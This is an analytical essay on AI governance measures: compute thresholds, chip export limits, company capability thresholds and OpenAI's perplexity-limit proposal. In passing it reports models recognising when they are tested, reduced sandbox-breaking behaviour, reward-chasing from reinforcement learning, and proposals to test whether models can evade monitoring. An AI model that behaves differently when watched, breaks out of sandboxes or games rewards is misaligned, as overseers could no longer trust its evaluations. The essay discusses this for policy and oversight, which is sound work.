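ChinaTalk's modelling also suggests that every ten percentage points of rented compute the rule stops would delay China's supply of computing power for frontier training by a little over a month, as of the end of 2028, so stopping half would delay it by five or six months. The estimate doesn't cover the quality of Chinese models, which can also improve through copying or theft. About half of the spread in ChinaTalk's results comes from uncertainty about how much renting the rule will stop, which depends on how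 many licences BIS grants, how it reads the recommender exception and how many customers hide behind intermediaries. One suspected intermediary, the Singapore company Megaspeed, reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips and is now under criminal investigation.

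## Do fixed thresholds keep picking out the most capable systems?

Fixed chip limits and training thresholds cover more chips and models every year, but only a training threshold can miss the best ones. A chip limit still covers better chips because they have a higher total processing performance (TPP). Training a better model doesn't always take more operations, and some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

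### How the chip limit ages

The best chips now score far above the limit of 4,800, with the B200 at 7.5 times the limit and the B300 at about 11 times. By mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes both chips, supplied about half the peak computing power of all AI chips sold so far, according to Epoch AI estimates in a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The limit now covers most of the world's AI computing power when older Hopper chips, such as the H100, are included.

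TPP understates how fast the gap is growing for inference. Epoch AI's index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent with a long text already in memory. It takes into account memory, links between chips and low-precision arithmetic as well as speed. On this index, the GB300, a B300 paired with Nvidia's own central processor, has eight times the capacity of an H200, though its TPP is only about 3.4 times as high. The index measures potential capacity, and in a test with a real model the GB300 delivered about half of what Epoch AI had calculated. Epoch AI expects the next generation, Rubin, to increase capacity by another factor of 2.2.

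The H200 is in the class of chips that China has been able to buy under licence since January 2026. If BIS leaves the performance ceiling for that class at 21,000, it will become outdated, just as the 4,800 limit has.

### How many models exceed the training thresholds?

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations and two with more than 10^26, according to the Epoch AI data used for a forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also lists over 30 above 10^25. Both counts date from 2025 and must be higher by now.

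They are also estimates, since most developers keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI reviewed all recent releases from companies known to have enough hardware, such as Google, OpenAI and ByteDance. To find large models from lesser-known developers, it looked for models that scored at least as well on benchmarks as the weakest model known to exceed 10^25 FLOP. This method infers compute from ability, so it becomes less reliable as small training runs produce better models.

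Kumar and Manning forecast the count in three steps:

1. They projected the compute available for all AI work, with a median growth rate of about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
2. They assigned 40% of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
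3. They divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern in 296 models from 2017 to 2023.

| Models covered | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, total by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26, total by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, new each year | 14 to 16 | 6 to 35 |

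The historical pattern explains why the number of models above a fixed threshold grows faster each year. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest, and about 9% into the next band down, models between a hundredth and a tenth of its size. The upper band got ten times the compute, but each of its models used about ten times as much, so the two bands held similar numbers of models. Suppose every band gets 15 new models a year and the largest run grows fourfold annually. The range between a fixed threshold and the largest run then widens by 0.6 of a band each year, so each year brings about nine more new models above the threshold than the year before. That adds about 125 models above 10^25 from 2025 to 2028. With the older ones, the total is not far from the median of 165.

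Kumar and Manning warn that the database includes only notable models, so the true count is probably higher. The number subject to legal duties could be lower, because a model released only in China, for example, falls outside European rules.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the largest training runs will keep growing as they did before 2024. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. One reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 operations would occupy at least 200,000. The other reason was that researchers had found ways to improve models with less compute. If developers keep choosing these methods, the forecast of 81 models above 10^26 operations will be too high, even if the number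 of highly capable models grows faster than expected.

### Fewer operations for the same ability

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later. The compute needed for a given ability would fall tenfold in roughly 15 months, and the American threshold is ten times the European one.

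Epoch AI estimates how fast software has improved by comparing the rise in leading models' abilities over time with the compute used to train them. It uses a statistical analysis to separate the gains due to more compute from those due to better software. The result depends on the compute figures, most of which are estimates by outsiders. If those figures are too high for the most efficient developers, software has improved faster than estimated.

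Fixed thresholds were too high to pick out some of one leading developer's most capable models. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in a post that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases far fewer (Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarises the post). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan also wrote that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26. The developer would still need compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

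Anthropic did not publish a total for each model. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the company's figure already includes the training that follows pre-training, so a stricter count would not bring these models above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" means the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have exceeded 10^26. If they did, the American thresholds still cover Anthropic's best models but miss many that are nearly as good.

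Independent evidence supports Kaplan on the main point. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR's best guess was that AI was speeding up the research. It cautioned that the faster progress might be limited to well-specified tasks that are easy to grade.

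State law can therefore miss some of the most capable models, the ones it was most meant to cover. A company can release a record-setting model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations without publishing the transparency report that California requires for a model above 10^26. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said relying on this threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside the rules. The EU's lower threshold probably still covers most of the Claude models in question. McCandlish expected a threshold of 10^25 to bring more of them under regulation.

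### What a training total leaves out

Some of the missing ability comes from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared models on their pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before this stage begins. 机器之心 gives the figures, along with each model's score on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks:

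| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A lower loss means that a model predicts text better, but Anthropic and OpenAI measured loss on different text, so only models from the same company are comparable. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. OpenAI also used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better on Epoch AI's scale by about as much as leading models improve in an average year.

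Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the stage that the known scaling laws described. This advice is now outdated. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pre-training, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Counting every stage, as the EU does, is better, but the total still gives every operation equal weight, even if one used for reinforcement learning adds more ability than one used for pre-training.

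No training threshold counts the operations a model performs when people use it. Reasoning models such as o3 write out long intermediate steps before they answer. If a user lets such a model work ten times as long on a hard problem, it performs about ten times as many operations and may find a better answer, but its training total stays the same. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) lists step-by-step reasoning, longer inputs and software tools among the methods that improve a model without more training compute. A chip limit does restrict this computing, since a company needs chips to run a model as well as to train it.

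Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, creates another gap. The new model's developer benefits from the operations that trained the stronger model but does not have to count them. The EU's total includes the generation of synthetic data, but on a plain reading this covers only the operations that produced the text. Chinese developers have used distillation on a large scale. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to Chinese distillation in February 2026.

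The best Chinese models appear to have needed little training compute. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* estimates that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 took 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months at 35% utilisation. If 2,500 chips ran for 75 days at 16 bits, they performed about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, or twice as many at 8 bits. The paper's estimate of 500 to 600 chips for MiniMax-M3 implies about 3 × 10^24 operations at 16 bits. So the American threshold is several times too high to cover Kimi K3, and the EU's presumption may not cover MiniMax-M3.

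### Is a first filter enough?

Sara Hooker, the critic whom Heim and Koessler set out to answer, led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, whose policy paper draws on her work. In that paper, Cohere contrasted compute thresholds with medicine's threshold for low birth weight, which is clearly and directly linked to harm. The company argued that training compute has no such link because risk also depends on the training data, the safety work and how people use the model. Regulators might therefore burden large, harmless models while paying too little attention to small, dangerous ones, and developers might design their models to stay below the threshold.

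Cohere develops models, so it had an interest in the question, and some of its evidence is weaker than it looks. For example, it noted that Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B. Those numbers are billions of parameters, not operations, and a small model trained on far more data can take as much compute as a larger one. Llama-3 is also the newer model, so the comparison mostly shows that methods have improved, which defenders of thresholds already accept.

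Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of a threshold. They described it as a first filter, which does not decide which models are dangerous or what safeguards they need. It has to work before training starts, so it cannot rely on tests of a finished model. They also argued that a developer gains little by cutting compute to escape the rules, because with the same training method, less compute produces a less capable model.

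This answers the complaint about harmless large models well. If the filter catches one, the developer only loses some time and money testing it. It answers the complaint about dangerous small models much less well, because a model that passes under the filter never reaches the closer tests. Heim and Koessler acknowledged such models and left them partly to other laws. They also expected efficiency gains to erode thresholds gradually. But at a sixfold improvement each year, a threshold that was right when a legislature started drafting can be wrong by a factor of ten before the law takes effect.

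The harm done when a threshold misses a capable model depends on the rest of the law. The European Commission can also designate models below 10^25, so its threshold serves as a first filter. California, New York and Illinois have no comparable way to add a model below 10^26. In those states the threshold determines whether a model is covered, a role that Heim and Koessler said compute should not have on its own.

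### Which way should a threshold move?

Cohere recommended thresholds that change over time, and Heim and Koessler agreed that regulators should update them, but it is not obvious whether to raise or lower them. Better training methods are a reason to lower them, because developers can then build equally capable models with less compute. The reasons to raise them are that regulators may learn that models at the current level pose little risk, that society may get better at defending itself, and that cheaper computing brings ever smaller companies under the rules.

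The table compares a fixed threshold with two simple rules for changing it. One divides the threshold by six each year, so that it keeps corresponding to the same level of ability. The other sets it at a tenth of the largest run, as in Kumar and Manning's "frontier-connected" thresholds. For illustration, the table assumes that the largest run uses 3 × 10^26 operations in 2026 and grows fourfold a year.

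| End of year | Fixed | Same ability | A tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 2027 | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.8 × 10^26 |
| 2029 | 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^27 |

After three years the two moving thresholds differ by a factor of about 4,000. The one tied to the largest run keeps the regulator's work steady, at around 15 new models a year. But it makes sense only if a model's danger depends on how close it is to the frontier, and a model that can help build a weapon does not become safer when a competitor trains a bigger one. This threshold also worsens the problem Kaplan disclosed. If one company trained a huge model, the threshold would rise for everyone, and efficient developers could more easily stay below it. Regulators would also have to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually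 keep secret.

The threshold tied to ability, by contrast, would cover too many models. By 2029 it would cover training runs that cost about $320,000 at the price Heim and Koessler assumed for 10^26 operations, and less if computing gets cheaper. Hundreds of companies and universities could afford one. A regulator could not examine all their models closely, and by then many of these abilities would be available in models that anyone can download.

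Lawmakers are debating a simpler change, lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, which Anthropic has recommended since June 2026. McCandlish conceded that this might affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. David Sacks, who had defended the H200 sales, objected in October to a draft bill with the same threshold and said Anthropic had written it. He wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

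Sacks is right about the direction, since 10^25 operations already cost only about $7 million in 2024. But a size test, such as the $500 million in revenue that the state laws use, would spare start-ups from the heavier duties however cheap computing became. The stronger objection is that, at the sixfold rate, moving from 10^26 to 10^25 makes up for about 15 months of progress, after which lawmakers would face the same decision again. A low threshold for large companies, combined with a power to designate other models, would work better over time than either moving formula, though it would still need officials who can judge ability directly.

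### What did the chip limit achieve?

The chip limit was meant to hold back Chinese AI, so the obvious test is how far behind Chinese models are. ChinaTalk reports Epoch AI's finding that they have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk adds about two months because Epoch AI dates models by their public release, and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Some allowance is reasonable because, by Anthropic's figures, its best unreleased model in November scored 186.3 on AECI, compared with 179.4 for its best public one.

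A gap of seven to nine months could mean that the limit has worked well or hardly at all, because nobody knows what the gap would have been without it. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. In the best attempt to estimate the effect, the Institute for Progress calculated that this advantage alone should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of that lead. The 13-month figure is plausible, since a 16-fold advantage amounts to a lead of ten or eleven months if training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold. The estimate for distillation rests on much weaker evidence, mainly experiments by DeepSeek.

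Even if both figures are right, they measure the effect of having fewer chips, not the effect of the chip limit. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Some of that difference would exist without any export rule, because American companies have more money to spend on chips. Separate controls on chipmaking equipment have also held back Chinese manufacturers, and Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20 and delayed imports of the H200. For its first year, the limit did not keep the H800 out of China.

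In its November analysis, Unemployment Labs investigated which chips Chinese developers actually used. A developer begins training by filling the model with random numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called a seed. How the chip lays out these numbers depends partly on how many processor cores it has, and traces of the numbers survive in the finished weights. Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for one that reproduced the traces. Chance alone should produce a match of at most about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation. The strongest matches for six Chinese models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and all pointed to Blackwell chips. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

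DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group released the six models between April and November 2026. These companies almost certainly had access to Blackwell chips. The match identifies the hardware that created the initial numbers, but only makes it likely that the developers trained the models on the same hardware. If they rented the chips abroad before the Remote Access Rule, they may not have broken any rule, although BIS now disputes that for some rentals.

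The use of some Blackwell chips also does not mean that the limit failed. Unemployment Labs estimates that each run used roughly 500 to 3,000 of them, and a country could obtain that many even if the limit blocked nearly all the chips its companies wanted. The newest models it could read from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Hopper chips. Blackwell chips may be scarce, or those companies may not have switched yet. Smuggling figures have the same weakness. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference measures how much got through but not how much was stopped.

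Prices are better evidence that the controls restrict supply. Unemployment Labs uses a cost of about $70,000 per Blackwell chip, based on a large installation in Malaysia, or $560,000 for eight. Sellers in mainland China have been asking more than 20 million yuan, about $2.8 million, for a Blackwell server. If those servers hold eight chips, Chinese buyers pay around five times as much. They would be unlikely to pay that much if they could easily get the chips another way. The limit has therefore very probably made frontier computing scarcer and more expensive in China, but it is still unknown how many months of the gap between models this explains.

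## When do rules test for capability instead of counting compute?

Some developers now build frontier models with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a government worried about dangerous abilities has good reason to test for them directly. A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which a developer must add safeguards or take other steps. So far, AI companies have set most of these thresholds themselves. The laws mainly use compute to decide which developers have duties, then leave the details of testing to those developers. California, for example, requires large developers to define capability thresholds for catastrophic risk in their published frameworks but lets each company choose the level.

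According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers usually specify in advance which abilities would create an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, then test their models for those abilities. To test whether a model helps with biological weapons, a developer might ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and measure how much more often those with the model succeed.

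### Where companies draw the line

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines them as follows:

- CB-1: the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.
- CB-2: the model could functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

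The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two capability levels. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is developing a Critical one. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets "critical capability levels" and adds early-warning tests, which should raise an alert before a model reaches a level.

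All these thresholds are stated in words. Anyone with a data sheet can check whether a chip's total processing performance (TPP) reaches 4,800, but no instrument measures whether a model can replace a rare expert. A company has to choose tests that approximate that ability and decide which results mean the model has met the threshold.

### The judgement on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and judged that it had not reached CB-2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone but blocks most biology research requests, which a weaker model then answers. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly. Other business customers can use it through Anthropic's code-scanning product.

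The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main evidence, a test in which Anthropic gave participants 16 hours to work on one of two research scenarios with the model's help. One scenario was about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other was about rare-earth elements. Each scenario had 16 participants, and graders scored the reports.

Thirteen of the bacteriophage participants and 14 of the rare-earth participants said they could not have completed the task in time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the model made the work about seven times faster.

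But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated one overall came from a team of bacteriophage experts. The model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. That supports the decision fairly well, because CB-2 is about replacing experts, and a model that speeds up their work without supplying their judgement doesn't replace them.

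The significant practical problems that the teams reported weaken the evidence. Anthropic attributed them partly to the software and tools around the model, so better tools might raise the scores without any change to the model. A group trying to build a weapon could also spend far longer than 16 hours getting the tools to work.

thezvi agreed with the decision but asked which score would have led to a different one. Anthropic's models improve a little with each release, so the company can reasonably judge each one to be only slightly more capable than the last. thezvi doubted that this method would catch a sudden change in advance. Setting a pass mark before the test, such as 6 out of 10 for feasibility, would answer part of the criticism. It would also be somewhat arbitrary, because nobody knows which score on a harmless exercise corresponds to the ability to develop a weapon.

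Anthropic has also judged models by comparing them with one it had already assessed. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, the company found Opus 5 about as capable as the earlier Mythos 5, so it treated Opus 5 as having passed the same thresholds and no others. This saves work, but an error in judging the first model carries over to the second.

### A capability threshold with a number

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more precise because it depends on whether AI is doubling the speed of the company's progress. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic said it believed its internal use of the model did not have this effect. thezvi called this indefensible. The central estimate was a 1.88-fold speedup, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 repeated calculations gave 2 or more. METR had just estimated a speedup of about 1.9-fold, and possibly as much as 3-fold,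 for a later internal model.

The day after the release, Anthropic updated its stock-market filing to say that it had met the threshold. Its policy applies if the company observes "or expects" the acceleration. Anthropic said it had based the decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

A number therefore made the criticism easier to state but didn't settle the case, because the estimate was 6% below the threshold and its margin of error was about three times that gap. The A100 is only 4% above the chip limit, but nobody disputes that it needs a licence, because its score is calculated from a data sheet and has no margin of error.

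A company can also set aside a result that reaches its threshold. In a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are sound, but they applied equally before the model took the test. If a company accepts a test only when the model scores below the threshold, the threshold places no real limit on the company.

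### Using compute to decide when to test

The first company frameworks used compute to schedule capability tests. Under its September 2023 policy, Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" and at least every three months. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 required tests after any increase of more than twofold. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

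Effective compute is roughly the number of operations an older, fixed training method would need to produce the same model. If a developer trains two models a year apart with the same number of operations, and its methods improve sixfold in between, the second has six times the effective compute of the first. The second model would be due for testing under all three schedules, although both would fall on the same side of a legal threshold.

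Training compute is growing fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, so effective compute grows 24-fold a year. At that rate, the twofold rule would require a test about every two and a half months, the fourfold rule every five and the sixfold rule every seven. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 ten weeks apart, so testing each release now means testing at least as often as the strictest of these rules would require. A compute schedule is still useful for models that a company uses internally and never releases.

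These schedules use compute to trigger closer scrutiny, as Heim and Koessler recommended. A mistake does less harm here than in the state laws, because a slightly wrong interval only makes a test early or late.

### When each measure is available, and who can check it

| Measure | When the figure is available | Who can check it | What checking requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip specification | Before the sale | The exporter, BIS or an independent laboratory | A data sheet, or tests on a sample of chips |
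| Training compute | As an estimate before training, exactly at the end | The developer, and partly its cloud provider | Records of which chips ran, for how long and at what utilisation |
| Capability | After there is a model to test | The developer and testers it admits | Access to the model without safeguards, specialists, and days or weeks of work |

Figures available earlier are weaker evidence of danger. An exporter knows a chip's speed before anyone has decided what to train on it. A regulator that waits for a capability test knows much more, but by then the model already exists, so employees may be using it and someone could steal it.

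Checking a model's capabilities also takes more work than checking its training compute. The two biology scenarios took up to 512 hours of participants' time, not counting the time needed to grade their reports. If the developer handed over its logs, an auditor could check the same model's training compute with some multiplication.

Few outsiders can check a capability judgement. Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5.1 tests itself. For version 5.2, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and the firm Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's AI research, but was uncertain. thezvi suspected from METR's account that METR had been able to run only a few tests.

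A capability test can prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. The testers may have prompted the model poorly, or it may have behaved differently because it recognised the test. Suspicions of being tested appeared more often in the output of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in that of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security. The problem is new to this field because a chip runs at the same speed in a laboratory as in a data centre.

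### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a measure that falls between compute and capability. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone.

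Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further, proposing limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first limit to focus on how well people can monitor a model, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. It said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, without knowing whether its competitors followed comparable standards.

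Perplexity is easiest to understand from an example. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave the ones that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16. Multiplied together, these make 1/256. The fourth root of that, a kind of average for the four, is 1/4, and perplexity is its inverse:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ)^(1/n) = 4

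On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect one would have a perplexity of 1. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is the pre-training loss discussed earlier. OpenAI published the figures in the middle column. The last column assumes natural logarithms, as is usual in this field.

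| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began to produce major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Perplexity has a clear advantage over a count of operations because it falls when a better training method helps a model predict text, even if training took no more compute. For this reason, a METR employee whom thezvi quotes considered it much better than compute alone. Developers can also measure perplexity throughout pre-training and stop at an agreed level, which they cannot do with an ability they discover only afterwards. It also doesn't become too easy for models as they improve, as most benchmarks do.

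A perplexity figure does not show what a model can do. Pachocki wrote that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level, and that he does not know what will appear at 0.68 to 0.70. A limit in that range would be a precaution against unknown abilities. It would also be a poor fit for OpenAI's stated aim of limiting AI relative to people, because the company has given no human score on the scale.

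### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan's 4 December post, which disclosed Anthropic's training compute, was a reply to Pachocki. In it, Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

First, perplexity ignores reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* points out that a limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses advances outside pre-training, so the dispute is over how much that matters.

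Kaplan's second objection is that developers could manipulate the measure once a limit depended on it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, by Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a crude example. A developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to every token containing a Z, and a single zero in the formula makes the perplexity infinite. By that measure, the model would be the worst ever made and far from any limit.

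An auditor would notice that trick, but a change in how the developer divides text into tokens is harder to judge. If the text in the example were split into eight tokens instead of four, and the model still gave it a probability of 1/256, the perplexity would be 2 instead of 4, even though the model's predictions hadn't changed. A developer near the limit could therefore use longer tokens to make its model look weaker. Measuring per character would prevent this, but someone would still have to choose the text. Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's internal code, which competitors can't use to test their own models. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily make a shared test set.

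Third, Kaplan argued that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated misalignment score is 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, its smallest recent model, and 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). This is only weak evidence for the argument, because the models differ in more than pre-training and, as Kaplan noted, increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

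Kaplan preferred a mix of measures: benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors based at the company. He also suggested waiting before using a new model to develop its successor. These measures would cover more of the danger, but they lack the single number that made OpenAI's proposal attractive, and most of them require the kind of judgement that Anthropic's critics questioned over Mythos 5.2.

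Larsen and colleagues shared several of these concerns and added another. Under a perplexity limit, companies could keep discovering better training methods without using them at full scale. If someone stole the methods, or the limit ended, progress could jump. They still favoured the limit, provided a reasonable third party enforced it, because it would give people more time and others could add to it later. That seems right for a first step, but a perplexity limit would not be enough on its own for long because, as they acknowledge, post-training alone might produce an AI that outperforms human researchers.

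There is no agreement to enforce yet. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a date, and that Microsoft's AI chief objected that the companies' scores are not directly comparable. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that the proposal did not specify who would check whether a developer had reached the safety milestone.

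### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should single out companies, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, instead of measuring models. California already applies a similar test based on revenue, but only to developers whose models have passed 10^26 operations.

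The best argument from supporters of a spending test is that much of the danger comes from a company's overall conduct. Poor security, careless internal use of unreleased models and a weak safety culture affect every model it develops, but a training compute total doesn't measure them. A spending test also still works when training methods change. Kaplan's disclosure makes this argument stronger than it was in 2025, because a developer that avoids very large training runs still has to pay for researchers and experiments. Accountants can check spending without access to the model, and the test would also cover well-funded start-ups that a revenue test misses.

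The main objection to a spending test is that a small company can build a dangerous model. Training a biological model at the lower threshold in Biden's executive order costs so little that its developer could stay under any plausible spending limit. A company that distils a competitor's model also avoids much of the spending that would have brought it under the rules. A spending test can therefore replace the 10^26 threshold for identifying the leading laboratories, but it can't replace the lower biological threshold or a power to designate individual models, like the European Commission's.
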